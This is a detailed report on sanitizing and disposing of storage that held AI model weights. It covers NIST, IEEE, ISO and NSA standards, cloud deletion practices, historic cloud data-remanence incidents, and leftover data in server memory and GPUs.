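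Extra passes don't fix the weaknesses of overwriting. On a 30 TB hard disk, three passes take about 100 hours instead of 33, and each pass misses the same retired sectors. On a solid-state drive, all three may leave old data in the hidden space. In their July 2025 draft, since withdrawn, Chandramouli and Hibbard advised against multi-pass procedures, some with as many as 39 passes, because they achieve "very little confidentiality protection". The final text is milder and, according to Connolly, explains that Clear does not need several passes on some media and that anyone who wants more assurance should use Purge or Destroy.

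### Choosing a level

The owner first rates how much harm disclosure would do. On the scale federal agencies use, low means limited harm, moderate means serious, and high means severe or catastrophic. The other main factors are whether anyone will reuse the medium and whether it will leave the organization's control. The table follows Connolly's account of the final text.

| Sensitivity of the data | Reuse inside the organization | Release outside it |
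|---|---|---|
| Low | Purge preferred, though Clear may be enough | Purge may be enough |
| Moderate | Purge | Purge may be enough |
| High | Purge | Destroy |

Chandramouli and Hibbard noted in the July draft that destroying a storage medium that nobody will reuse may be the simplest and cheapest choice, whatever data it held.

The draft also told owners to assume that any medium in a system holds information as sensitive as the system's overall rating. If a developer spreads its weights over 1,000 drives in a system rated high, every drive counts as high, even though each holds only 0.1% of a copy. This may seem excessive for such a small fragment, but it means the developer doesn't have to work out everything each drive has ever stored, including hundreds of deleted checkpoints.

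### Verification and validation

After sanitizing a device, staff verify that the operation finished successfully. They then validate the result by deciding whether the operation removed the data it was supposed to remove. Connolly reports that the final text separates these steps more clearly than the 2014 revision did and adds validation to the certificate that records each sanitization.

An operation can pass the first check and fail the second. If a technician degausses a solid-state drive, the degausser may run perfectly, but the data will still be there. Overwriting a solid-state drive can also finish without an error but leave a substantial amount of data in the hidden space. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard gave both examples, along with unqualified staff, badly calibrated equipment, and a shredder that produces pieces 50% larger than the organization allows. An organization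 that rejects a result has to repeat the work with another technique or move to a higher level.

The sources differ on how much of a drive staff should read back. For Clear and for Purge by command, the July draft relied on the tool's completion status, any errors and the health of the drive. Under the draft, staff didn't need to sample the contents unless their organization required it. SNIA's *Media Sanitization* describes stricter checks for organizations whose policies require them. After Clear, staff read random locations spread across the whole addressable space and covering at least 5% of it. After Purge, they read the whole drive, although a sample may be enough if they have good reason to trust the hardware and firmware.

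A 5% sample is good at catching a drive that didn't carry out the command, but poor at finding a small remnant. If data survives in 100 scattered places, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it survives in only one place, the chance is 95%, and one place is enough to hold an encryption key. Even a full read can't reach a solid-state drive's hidden space, so validating a Purge on such a drive requires other evidence, such as laboratory tests on identical drives.

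Reading back a drive to verify sanitization is least informative after a cryptographic erase. SNIA notes that staff can check whether the data looks random and differs from what the drive returned before the erase, but they have no predictable pattern to compare it with.

### From techniques to a sanitization program

The 2014 revision had appendices with instructions for each type of device. In Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard kept detailed guidance only for cryptographic erase. For everything else, they recommend complying with the engineering standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard the organization has approved. The reason given in the final text, as Connolly quotes it, is that "these sanitization techniques need to be updated on a regular basis". For example, a degausser that worked on the disks of 2014 may not erase heat-assisted (HAMR) disks.

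Most of the guidance now concerns how to run a sanitization program. The July draft took the program's main elements from ISO/IEC 27040, an international standard for storage security. The organization writes a policy, decides which media the policy covers, sanitizes them, judges whether the results are adequate and keeps records. The policy sets a minimum sanitization level for each class of data and covers staff training, equipment testing and the assurances that drive vendors must provide. For each device, a certificate lists the manufacturer, model, serial number, sanitization level and technique.

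Certificates alone can't establish that an organization has sanitized everything. If a developer buys 1,000 drives and has 998 certificates, every certificate may be accurate while two drives are missing. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore suggested in the draft that organizations record each device when it arrives, when it leaves its last place of use and when it reaches the place where it will be sanitized. For model weights, those records matter as much as the choice of technique, because a drive that nobody is tracking won't be sanitized.

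Revision 2 also changed the status of some techniques. According to Connolly, it states that degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique", and that owners should use shredding and pulverizing only for the least sensitive data. It warns that future computers, including quantum computers, could make cryptographic erase insufficient for data that stays sensitive for a long time.

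### What IEEE 2883 and ISO/IEC 27040 add

IEEE 2883, published in 2022, supplies the device-specific detail that NIST removed. SNIA (2022) describes it as a standalone standard with conformance requirements and with techniques for each type of medium and interface. It uses the same levels as NIST but calls the third Destruct. The standard requires sanitization to cover old data, metadata and over-provisioned space as well as current files.

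*The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) explains that the specification for NVMe drives and OCP's specification for data-center solid-state drives both refer to IEEE 2883 for their Purge requirements. A developer can therefore write IEEE 2883 into a purchase contract and avoid discovering years later that its drives have no suitable command. A companion document, IEEE 2883.1, appeared in 2025. Blancco reports that it offers structured ways to choose a sanitization level based on the data's risk profile.

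Encryption standards are changing too. Chandramouli and colleagues point to the 2025 revision of IEEE 1619, which defines the encryption method in most self-encrypting drives. It recommends encrypting at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 TB) with one key and sets a firm limit of 256 tebibytes. A 30 TB disk holds about 27 tebibytes, so using a single key for the whole disk would far exceed the recommendation but stay within the limit. Most self-encrypting drives may need changes as a result, so an owner who relies on cryptographic erase should ask the vendor how much data each key protects.

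ISO/IEC 27040 (second edition, January 2024) adds requirements about evidence. According to SNIA, an organization has to identify the form of storage, verify the result, and document the sanitization. The standard is influential because it is linked to ISO/IEC 27001, which auditors use to certify how companies manage information security. ISO/IEC 27002, the guidance that accompanies 27001, refers readers to 27040 for storage, and Chandramouli and colleagues report that auditors now check storage explicitly. But an auditor examines a company's process and some of its records, so a certified company can still lose a drive.

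### The NSA's destruction rules

NIST's guidelines don't cover national security systems, for which the NSA has its own, stricter rules. NIST defines sanitization as making data infeasible to recover with a given level of effort, whereas the NSA requires protection against "any known technique or analysis" and expects the process to leave the device inoperable. The NSA's manual has no equivalent of a NIST Purge that preserves a drive for reuse, though it makes an exception for volatile memory, which loses its contents without power.

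| Medium | Largest particle after disintegration | Other methods in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional hard disk | 2 mm | Degauss and then deform the platters, or incinerate above 670°C |
| HAMR hard disk | No size listed | Incinerate above 670°C |
| Solid-state drive | 2 mm | Incinerate above 500°C |
| Magnetic tape | About 2 mm | Degauss, or incinerate above 650°C |
| Ordinary working memory (DRAM) | 2 mm | Remove all power, including backup batteries, for at least an hour |

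NSA (2020) requires solid-state drives to be reduced to particles with edges no longer than 2 mm, and NSA (2025) sets the same limit for hard disks. Flash memory must be reduced to small particles because a chip package that may hold a terabyte measures only about 12 by 18 mm and could pass whole through a shredder that cuts hard disks into wide strips.

SNIA questions whether 2 mm is small enough for a hard disk. It reports that IEEE 2883 no longer approves shredding or pulverizing, because a 2 mm square of platter can contain large amounts of recoverable data. By a rough calculation, a 20 TB disk with ten platters stores about 1 TB on each platter side, which has an area of some 5,400 square millimeters, so a 2 mm square holds about 0.7 GB per side, or 1.5 GB in all. That is 0.07% of the invented trillion-parameter model's 16-bit weights, far below the 1% that RAND was unsure about, but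 easily enough to hold passwords and keys. To reduce the risk further, the NSA tells staff to destroy media in bulk where feasible and mix the debris.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. A machine that cuts drives into 2 mm pieces could be called a shredder or a disintegrator. SNIA includes disintegration in one list of approved methods but omits it from another. A disposal contract should therefore state the maximum particle size, because "shredded" could describe 2 mm grains or pieces the size of a playing card.

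The NSA also publishes lists of machines that have passed its tests. To pass, a disintegrator for solid-state devices must destroy at least 100 of them in an hour and jam no more than three times. The agency tests only the types of storage device that the vendor claims the machine can handle, and doesn't guarantee that a listed machine will keep performing. Permanent-magnet degaussers, for example, can lose strength permanently after a hard knock or in temperatures above 49°C, so the NSA requires operators to test them before each session.

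### Controls for disposal and repair

Two other NIST publications set out when organizations must sanitize media. SP 800-53 is a catalog of security controls for federal systems. Its control MP-6 requires organizations to sanitize media before disposing of them, letting them leave the organization's control or releasing them for reuse, and to match the strength of the method to the sensitivity of the data. For systems rated high, organizations must also approve, track, document and verify each disposal and regularly test their sanitization equipment and procedures. An optional addition requires two people to sanitize the media together. Another control, MP-5, requires organizations to protect and account for media during transport outside controlled areas.

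Control MA-2 requires a designated person to approve sending equipment off-site for maintenance or repair, and requires staff to remove specified information from the equipment before it leaves. The organization decides which information to specify, so a developer that adopts this control should list model weights and the keys and passwords that protect them.

SP 800-171 applies similar rules to contractors and other outside organizations that hold controlled unclassified information, which is government information that needs protection but isn't classified. They must sanitize media containing it before disposal, release or reuse. Revision 2 has a separate requirement to sanitize equipment before off-site maintenance. Revision 3, published in 2024, merges this into the general rule, but the Department of Defense built its certification program for contractors on Revision 2. An AI developer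 would normally be bound by SP 800-171 only if a government contract made its weights or data controlled unclassified information.

The rules on repair aren't fully consistent. Under the July draft of SP 800-88, equipment at an outside repair firm stays under the owner's control if the contract protects confidentiality, which could justify a lower level of sanitization. MA-2 requires staff to remove the specified information whatever the repair contract says. The stricter rule makes more sense for weights, because a contract might let the developer sue after a leak but couldn't undo the leak. If a drive is too damaged to erase, following MA-2 means destroying it instead of sending it for repair.

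### One drive, two destinations

Suppose a technician removes a working 7.68 TB solid-state drive from an inference server, and the drive holds all 2 TB of the invented model's 16-bit weights. Disclosing the weights could cause severe, irreversible harm, so the developer rates the drive's sensitivity as high.

If the developer wants to reuse the drive in the same secured site, NIST recommends Purge. Under IEEE 2883, the technician could do this using the Sanitize command with block erase. If the drive encrypted the weights from the first write, the technician could add a cryptographic erase, which takes seconds. The technician then verifies that the drive reported success. Reading back every address at 5 GB per second would take about 26 minutes. To validate the result, the developer confirms that the technician used the right command and that the developer's own tests found no data left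 on drives with this firmware. If the drive doesn't support Purge or fails either check, the developer should destroy it.

Where a drive is reused within the site also matters. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard pointed out that two departments can hold equally sensitive data but have different rules about who may see it. A drive moved from the inference cluster to an office file server stays in the building but becomes available to people who were never allowed to access the weights. The developer could reasonably limit reuse to systems with equally strict access rules, so that any data the Purge missed is available only to people who already have access to it.

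If the drive is going to an outside firm, the choice for high-sensitivity data is Destroy. This rules out selling it to a refurbisher or returning it under warranty, even after a successful Purge. The developer loses the resale value or the replacement, which is small beside the cost of training the model. Under the NSA's rules, the developer would grind the drive into 2 mm particles or burn it above 500°C.

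If the outside firm destroys the drive at its own facility, the drive would leave the site with the weights still on it. The draft suggests a cryptographic erase before a device travels to a sanitization facility, and a developer could add a block erase for the same reason. Bringing the machine to the site and having staff watch would be safer still. Staff need to record the serial number before the drive goes in and measure some of the pieces afterwards, because a machine that is working properly could still produce 3 mm pieces when the limit is 2 mm.

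### What the owner still has to judge

The rating determines most of the later sanitization decisions, and it depends on whether the owner counts harm to others. A developer that considers only its own losses might rate an old model as moderate because a newer one has replaced it commercially. But if someone could use the old model to cause large-scale harm, the rating should stay high, and the drive should not leave the site intact.

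An owner also has to decide whether Purge is strong enough against the attackers it expects. NIST's test is based on the best laboratory techniques available now, and a state agency may have better ones. Chandramouli and colleagues, two of whom wrote SP 800-88, list as an open question whether Purge should still be defined by resistance to advanced laboratory techniques. They also ask what counts as proof of sanitization. A developer aiming for SL5 therefore has a reason to destroy every drive that has held weights, even those it could reuse.

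Finally, NIST accepts a technical standard that the organization itself has approved, so a company could in principle approve a weak procedure and still describe its program as following SP 800-88. To judge how well a developer protects retired drives, a customer or auditor needs to know which standard the developer uses and what minimum sanitization level it sets for weights.

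## What happens to data when cloud storage is released

A developer that rents storage from a cloud provider never handles the drives, so the provider decides how to sanitize them. The developer can delete files, but it can't overwrite a specific physical drive or watch it being shredded. When the developer gives the space back (deprovisioning), the provider may assign it to another customer, who might be able to read the old data. An outsider might also get the drive when the provider retires it.

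### From the delete request to the last backup

Google describes its deletion process in a document last updated in May 2024. Google aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a customer's request. A recovery period of up to 30 days may follow, in case the request was a mistake. Google then marks the space on its active systems, the servers in daily use, as available and overwrites it over time. This generally takes about two months from the request. Backups expire on their own schedule, and Google commits to finishing the whole process within about 180 days.

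Suppose a developer deletes the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from Google's cloud on January 1. The weights might be recoverable until January 31, remain on active systems until about March 1 and stay in backups until June 30. Google retires any component that fails a performance test, so a drive that fails in February could leave service with some of the deleted weights still on it. Those weights would be encrypted, because Google encrypts all stored customer data. In Cloud Storage, its object store, Google also deletes the encryption keys, which can make the data unreadable before it is overwritten.

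The time limits in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, depend on what the customer deletes, according to Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation*. The table compares them with Google's limits and with those for local drives at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| What the customer deletes or gives up | Recovery period | When the data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Data in Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | About two months on active systems, about 180 days including backups |
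| One stored file in Azure | None, unless the customer has turned on "soft delete" | Leaves the index at once, but with no set time for overwriting |
| A whole Azure storage account | Two weeks | Permanently deleted after that |
| An Azure subscription | 90 days | Within another 90 days, including backups |
| A local solid-state drive in an AWS server | None | AWS destroys the key when the server stops |

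In a blog post, Microsoft (2017) wrote that it rarely took more than two days to overwrite deleted data, but its later guidance doesn't guarantee when particular data will be gone from physical storage. Azure writes all new data in sequence, much as a solid-state drive does, and reclaims old space later. If a customer tries to overwrite a checkpoint with zeros, Azure therefore writes the zeros somewhere else. Microsoft warns that overwriting can't ensure that a secret has left the disk.

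Deletion also has to reach every replica. Microsoft keeps three copies of a customer's data in one facility, or six across two regions if the customer uses geo-redundant storage. Six copies of the invented model's 16-bit weights take 12 TB. Azure deletes the data in the first region immediately and in the second region later.

### What the next customer can read

How thoroughly a provider must clean released space depends on how directly the next customer can reach that space. A virtual disk looks like an ordinary drive to the customer's server, but it doesn't correspond to a single physical drive. The provider's software translates each address on the disk into a location on physical storage. TechTarget's *How Azure AWS Google handle data destruction in the cloud* quotes AWS documentation saying that AWS replicates each disk across multiple servers.

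Azure assigns physical space to a virtual disk only when the customer first writes to it. If the customer reads an address before writing to it, Microsoft's software returns zeros, whatever the physical drives contain. *Data protection in Amazon EC2* says AWS makes sure that a virtual disk's blocks contain either zeros or random-looking data before any customer uses them.

Object storage gives customers even less access to the underlying space. They request files by name and have no way to ask for an unused part of a drive.

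Microsoft argues that customers stay isolated from one another regardless of exactly when data is overwritten, because no customer can request a physical address. The argument is sound for other customers, but it doesn't cover the provider's own staff or whoever receives a retired drive. Microsoft acknowledged on an older page that an Azure administrator could read blocks marked as free, but said that no tool would show whose data they had held.

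Rented whole servers, known as bare metal, are harder to clean. In the simplest setup, the customer's operating system controls the drives directly, with no provider software to return zeros, so the provider has to erase the drives or destroy their keys before the next rental. AWS instead puts its own hardware between the processors and the drives. This hardware encrypts local solid-state drives with a separate key for each customer and volume, and AWS destroys the key when the server stops.

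Some hosts wait before they erase a customer's data. IOFlood, a small company that rents out dedicated servers, leaves a cancelled server switched off for at least three days before wiping its drives, in case the customer cancelled the wrong one. Until the wipe, anyone who could get to the drives could read any unencrypted weights on them.

### Old data on new virtual disks

In 2011 the British security company Context Information Security tested four cloud providers and found that two, Rackspace and VPS.NET, could expose one customer's data to the next. Context named the two in April 2012. On their servers, it had found fragments of other customers' databases and system information that might have helped an attacker take control of a server, according to Silicon UK's *“Dirty Disk” Vulnerability Threatens The Cloud*. The other two providers, Amazon and Gigenet, passed this test.

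Rackspace had been overwriting released space with zeros for years, but this didn't always work on an older platform for Linux servers. The company moved those customers to different virtualization software and cleaned up the remaining fragments. Context retested the system and confirmed the fix, according to Computer Weekly's *Investigation reveals serious cloud computing data security flaws*. Rackspace said it knew of no case in which an unauthorized person had viewed customer data.

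VPS.NET also installed a fix, but more than 250 other providers used the same platform, made by OnApp. OnApp offered wiping only as an option. Its chief visionary officer, Carlos Rego, told Computer Weekly that filling whole disk areas with zeros put so much load on the systems that some low-cost providers might not be able to afford it. He also questioned how useful the leftover data would be. That argument would be weak for model weights, because a large part of a weight file may be valuable and a single recovered password may give access to the rest.

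DigitalOcean had a similar failure the following year. The company had wiped every virtual server's disk when a customer destroyed the server, but as its business grew, the wiping slowed its systems. DigitalOcean then made wiping optional and off by default, and didn't email customers who managed their servers through its programming interface about the change. In December 2013 a developer, Jeffrey Paul, reported that new servers could contain earlier customers' data.

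Customers who used the programming interface might not have known they had a choice about wiping the disk. Versions 0.12.3 to 0.13.2 of Libcloud, a widely shared programming library, did not send the wipe request, according to MITRE's *CVE-2013-6480*, an entry in a public catalog of software flaws. A disk could therefore go back unwiped even if the customer's own code was correct.

In its first statement, on December 29, DigitalOcean denied that data had leaked between accounts and argued that data a customer hadn't asked it to wipe "should be considered not sensitive". Two days later the company called the change of default a mistake. It restored wiping for every destroyed server and added a layer that returns zeros for blocks the new customer hasn't written. Its chief executive said in *Scrubbing Data a Concern in the Digital Ocean Cloud* (Kerner, 2014) that the company would now accept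 the loss in performance.

These failures are more than twelve years old, and the companies fixed them. They are weak evidence about large clouds today, where encryption and software that returns zeros each give some protection if the other fails. But a similar failure now could expose more of a model. DigitalOcean's cheapest server in 2013 came with a 20 GB drive, which could hold only 4% of the invented model even at 4 bits per weight. One drive in a current inference server may hold all of it.

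### Firmware that survived reassignment

Wiping a server's drives doesn't reset the rest of the machine. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets the provider restart the machine or reinstall its operating system remotely. The controller has its own firmware, passwords and logs.

In February 2019 the security company Eclypsium published a test of whether IBM's SoftLayer cloud reset this controller between customers. The researchers rented a bare-metal server, made a harmless one-bit change to a comment in the controller's firmware, and added an extra administrator account. They returned the server and later rented it again through a different customer account, using its serial number to confirm it was the same machine. IBM had removed the extra administrator account, but the altered firmware and the controller's logs were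 still there, and its main password hadn't changed.

Eclypsium named the problem Cloudborne. For model weights, the main danger is to the server's next customer. A management controller can reach the server's files and memory, so malicious firmware left by one customer could copy weights that the next one loads, even if the provider has fully erased the drives. A smaller leak runs in the usual direction, from the previous customer to the next, who could learn from the surviving logs what the previous one had done.

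Before reassigning a server, IBM responded by reinstalling the controller's factory firmware, erasing its logs and generating new passwords. IBM said it had found no sign of malicious use, according to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019). It rated the flaw low severity, while Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's rating seems more accurate for a developer that loads valuable weights onto rented servers, because the controller has more power over the machine than the customer's operating system does.

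Eclypsium tested only IBM, though it argued that the problem could affect any provider. AWS calls the underlying risk "serial single-tenancy", meaning that one customer after another has direct control of the same hardware. *The components of the Nitro System* describes AWS's defense, a motherboard chip that prevents the processors running the customer's software from changing any firmware. Before each start, a separate controller checks the server's firmware, including that of any management controller, and only then lets the main processors run. Preventing changes is a stronger design than cleaning up afterwards because the provider doesn't have to find every place a customer might have changed. Customers can't inspect the chip in the server they rent, so they have to rely on AWS's description.

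### Copies the customer leaves behind

A provider can delete only what the customer has asked it to delete. Most clouds offer snapshots, which are copies of a virtual disk saved at one moment. When a customer destroys a server at DigitalOcean, which now also rents out GPUs, its snapshots and attached storage volumes stay unless the customer ticks a box for each in the deletion window. That window doesn't list backups, which DigitalOcean keeps until their own deletion date. The company keeps billing for any remaining snapshots and volumes, so an invoice may be the first sign that an old copy of the weights still exists.

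A snapshot may also contain more than its owner expects. For example, a snapshot of an inference server's disk includes any decrypted weights that the server has cached there.

Object stores can keep earlier versions of each file. If a team saves ten successive versions of the 2 TB model under one name, the ordinary file listing shows a single 2 TB file, but the store holds 20 TB. If a customer turns on Azure's soft delete, it can recover deleted files, versions and snapshots for a period it chooses. Overwriting a file under this setting also saves a snapshot of the old contents, according to Nasuni, whose storage software runs on Azure. So if an engineer overwrote the weights with zeros as a precaution, Azure would keep another recoverable copy.

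Azure keeps a deleted storage account for two weeks, so Microsoft suggests that customers who don't want their data retained delete the individual files before the account. This works only if soft delete is off or its retention period has already run out.

Deleting the original also deletes any replicas that the provider maintains in other regions, but not snapshots that an engineer copied there, perhaps to start inference servers. Someone has to find and delete those separately. Customers can also lose control of a snapshot by sharing it with another account or making it public, because anyone who copies it keeps that copy after the customer deletes the original.

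### What a customer-held key changes

A customer that controls the key to its data can cryptographically erase the data by deleting the key, without waiting for the provider's deletion process. This also covers forgotten snapshots and backups with months left before they expire, provided that they all depend on the same key. Tenable's *Decommission Data and Media Securely* repeats an older AWS paper's advice that customers who need more control should encrypt with keys kept outside the cloud and delete the key, because AWS marks the storage blocks of deleted data as unallocated and leaves the drive in service.

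| Where the key is | Who can destroy it | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| With the provider | The provider | The provider's whole deletion process |
| In the provider's key service, under the customer's control | The customer | That the service keeps no other usable copy |
| Outside the cloud | The customer | That the provider kept no copy if it received the key during use |

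The middle option is common because the provider's storage can use the key automatically. Key services usually have a waiting period before they destroy a key, because a destroyed key can't be recovered. A developer that needs the weights gone by a certain date has to allow for this wait.

By default, Azure encrypts the data key with a 256-bit AES key that belongs to Microsoft. If the customer takes control, an RSA key of at least 2,048 bits encrypts it instead. The customer can then destroy the RSA key, but becomes dependent on public-key encryption, which future quantum computers threaten much more than they threaten AES. Microsoft stores the encrypted data keys separately, so someone with one discarded drive might not have the encrypted key to attack. Still, a developer concerned about the next few decades could encrypt the weights with its own AES key before uploading them, which would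 make Azure's method of encrypting the data key matter much less.

When a rented inference server caches decrypted weights on a local drive, only the provider's encryption protects that copy, not the customer's own key. On AWS, the customer can't supply the key for local solid-state drives or turn their encryption off. Stopping the server destroys that key.

### How providers retire their drives

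A drive may have held data from many customers by the time the provider removes it. Google tracks its storage equipment by barcode from purchase to destruction and uses measures such as metal detectors to stop drives from leaving the data center floor without authorization. Staff overwrite a retired hard disk with zeros and verify the result in several steps. If they can't erase a drive, they store it securely until they can crush or shred it.

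Google's description is mainly about hard disks. Overwriting with zeros alone could leave data in the hidden space of a solid-state drive, although encryption makes that less dangerous. The description also refers to the old Department of Defense manual and NIST's 2014 guidelines, because NIST's current revision came out more than a year after Google last updated the document.

According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, AWS treats drives that have stored customer data as critical and high-impact throughout their lives, and keeps them under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. Microsoft follows NIST's disposal process for data rated moderate, under which it purges or destroys the drives. A separate Microsoft page on data center assets also lists clearing, the weakest of NIST's three levels of sanitization.

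Under NIST's guidelines, the rating affects whether a drive that leaves the organization should be destroyed or may only need a Purge. Microsoft says it erases or destroys a failed drive before returning it to the manufacturer for replacement or repair. A developer that would never return its own drives under warranty may therefore accept such returns when it rents storage, without anyone having decided to. The Open Compute Project has written that cloud companies destroy every drive by default, so actual practice may be stricter than Microsoft's statement suggests.

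A single retired drive from storage shared by many customers poses little risk. The provider spreads each file over many drives and encrypts it, so a buyer would need both the right fragments and the keys. A local drive in a rented AI server is riskier because it may hold a complete model and has only one layer of encryption, or none if the host is less careful.

### What a customer can check

A customer can confirm that a deleted file no longer appears in Azure's index, which Microsoft describes as direct verification of deletion. This confirms that the service can't find the file, but not that the drives no longer hold it. The customer can also search its account for snapshots, read its invoices and check the log of its key service, but it can't inspect the physical storage.

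Even the written rules can be hard to apply. In *How does Azure delete the data*, Mayur (2021), a Microsoft support specialist, asked on behalf of a client how Azure protected the contents of a deleted virtual disk. Mayur had read Microsoft's page on destroying drives but couldn't tell which category of sanitization applied. Probably none did at that point, because those categories cover drives at the end of their life, and deleting a virtual disk only releases space on drives that stay in use.

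Independent auditors can see more, since AWS says that they may test its media disposal, depending on the compliance program. A customer relying on an audit report should check whether the audit covered disposal, and whether the auditor examined drives or only read the procedure. Even if the auditor examined a sample of drives, that can't establish what happened to the particular drives that held one customer's weights.

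Customers have less reason to trust that their data is erased when their provider rents from another provider. Upsun, which hosts applications, says in *Data deletion* that its own cloud providers wipe released volumes immediately before reuse and destroy retired media. Its customers must rely on Upsun's account of what other companies do. A developer that rents GPUs through a reseller could be in the same position and should ask whose staff remove the drives.

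A customer can negotiate stronger terms than the standard contract offers. Guidance from the UK's Ministry of Justice calls for an agreed chain of custody with the cloud provider, and for the provider to destroy the encryption keys or erase the disk in software before physically destroying it. The provider must also deliver the disks to the ministry for destruction if the ministry requires it. Delivery is realistic for servers that only one customer has used. A drive in shared storage also holds other customers' data, so the provider can't hand it over to any one of them. A developer that wants to destroy the drives itself therefore has to keep its weights on dedicated hardware.

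## What returned servers and accelerators still hold

A developer controls the parts in servers it owns, but it often gives some of them up while the server is still in use, as when a failed drive goes back under warranty or a technician replaces a motherboard. Leased servers go back whole to the leasing company. Some parts lose their data within seconds of losing power, while others keep it for years.

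### Which parts keep data without power

An AI server contains both volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and non-volatile memory, which keeps them. Dell's specification sheet *PowerEdge XE9680L* describes a server with up to 4 TB of ordinary memory and eight Nvidia GPUs with 141 or 180 GB of memory each. It boots from two small solid-state drives on a separate card, both holding the same data. A newer model, described in Dell's *PowerEdge XE9780*, can have eight GPUs with 270 GB each, or 2,160 GB in total, which is enough for the 16-bit weights of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model.

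For the smaller parts, a buyer can ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility. For example, Dell's public *Statement of Volatility* for the XE8545, a 2021 server sold with four Nvidia A100 GPUs, lists each memory component with its size, purpose and volatility. The table combines the larger parts of the newer servers with the smaller parts of the XE8545.

| Part | Size | Keeps data without power? | What it may hold |
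|---|---|---|---|
| Local solid-state drives | Often several TB each | Yes | A complete model |
| Two boot drives | Varies | Yes | Operating system, logs, passwords, misplaced copies of weights |
| Backup flash on a storage card | 8 GB | Yes | Data on its way to the disks when the power failed |
| Management controller's flash | 8 GB | Yes | Firmware and diagnostic tools |
| Security chip | 128 bytes | Yes | Encryption keys |
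| Main firmware chip | 32 MB | Yes | Code that starts the server |
| Ordinary memory | Up to 4 TB | No | Weights and keys in use |
| Memory on eight GPUs | 1.1 to 2.2 TB | No | Weights in use |

The storage card collects data in volatile memory before writing it to the disks, and if the power fails, it copies that data to its 8 GB of flash. The flash could hold only 0.4% of the invented model's 16-bit weights, but the copied data could include a password or key. Dell marks this flash "No" in the column for whether user programs can write to it, presumably because only the card itself does. A technician who checked only the parts marked "Yes" would miss it.

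The statement also omits the parts that matter most, including the data drives and GPUs. Dell excludes components that the customer chose as options, so the statement lists the firmware chip on the boot-drive card but not the boot drives. The XE8545 statement also has no column on how to clear each component, although Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the XR12, a non-AI server, does. A developer therefore has to combine the statement with its own record of installed options and ask Dell how to clear the remaining parts.

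If a security chip on the motherboard unlocks the server's encrypted drives, the same manufacturer may also receive the data and the key in separate returns. For example, a drive might fail in March and the motherboard in June.

### How quickly ordinary memory loses its data

Working memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer has to refresh it many times a second. Most security experts once assumed that the data disappeared almost as soon as the power went off.

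In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) tested that assumption on six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled parts of the memory with a known pattern, stopped refreshing it and counted the wrong bits. At operating temperatures of about 25 to 44°C, the fastest memory lost everything in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in about 35 seconds. Newer memory generally lost its data sooner, which they attributed to denser chips.

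Cooling made a far larger difference. The next table gives the longest interval reported for each of the four cooled computers. An error rate of 50% means the data is gone, because guessing would be just as accurate.

| Year of computer | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at about −50°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | No more than 0.000036% |
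| 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

Only 0.17% of the bits in a memory module from the oldest computer tested were wrong after an hour in liquid nitrogen, at about −196°C. Halderman and colleagues also cite a 1978 experiment in which a chip at that temperature lost no data in a week.

These results were alarming for laptop owners, because a thief who took a running or sleeping laptop could get the disk encryption key from its memory. They matter less for a returned server, which has usually been unplugged at room temperature for hours before a courier collects it.

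#### Newer memory

Processors later began to scramble data before writing it to memory, at first to reduce electrical noise. In *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017), Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues showed that they could still extract encryption keys from DDR4, the standard memory of the time, on Intel processors launched in 2015. They concluded that scrambling was no substitute for strong encryption of the whole memory, which AMD and Intel now offer in server processors. They also warned about non-volatile memory modules, which fit the same slots as ordinary ones but keep their contents when unplugged. A technician therefore needs to check a module's type before treating it as empty.

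The most recent measurements, in *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) by the firmware company 3mdeb, showed no practical difference between DDR4 and the newer DDR5. With most modules, anyone was unlikely to be able to extract useful data after 10 seconds without power at room temperature. One module took longer, so 3mdeb recommends waiting two minutes before leaving a computer unattended. It made no practical difference whether the computer shut down normally or lost power suddenly.

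Those tests covered consumer memory, whereas servers use error-correcting (ECC) memory. 3mdeb couldn't get usable results for ECC memory because the server's firmware overwrites all of it at startup. But Halderman and colleagues pointed out that ECC memory also retains data for a while, and that someone could avoid this overwriting by moving the module to a machine that doesn't clear it.

Newer memory chips still lose data faster when warm. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) reports tests on 368 chips of LPDDR4, a low-power type of memory. The rate at which cells lost data rose roughly tenfold for every 10°C of warming. The tests left about four seconds or less between refreshes, so they don't show how long a cold module would keep a large file. They suggest that a server just out of a warm rack loses its data faster than one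 in an unheated loading bay.

The NSA's rule of at least an hour without power leaves a wide margin because it is thirty times as long as 3mdeb's recommendation. A developer can follow it with little effort by leaving each server unplugged indoors for an hour before moving it to the loading bay.

### Leaks between users of a running accelerator

A GPU can also expose data while it is running if it doesn't clear its memory between programs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) described such a flaw in local memory, a small, fast area where a GPU keeps values it is about to reuse. On some GPUs, one user's program could read what another user's program had left there.

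On a large AMD graphics card, each run of the researchers' program could read about 5.5 MB. While another user's chatbot ran a model with 7 billion parameters, the leak added up to 181 MB per answer, enough to reconstruct that answer with high precision. Sorensen and Khlaaf tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the flaw in devices from three. Google later reported it in some products from a fourth, Imagination.

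| Manufacturer | Finding | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected, including data-center GPUs | Optional protective mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Several devices affected, including the M2 MacBook Air | Built into A17 and M3 chips; at least one older device also appeared fixed |
| Qualcomm | Affected | Firmware update for some devices |
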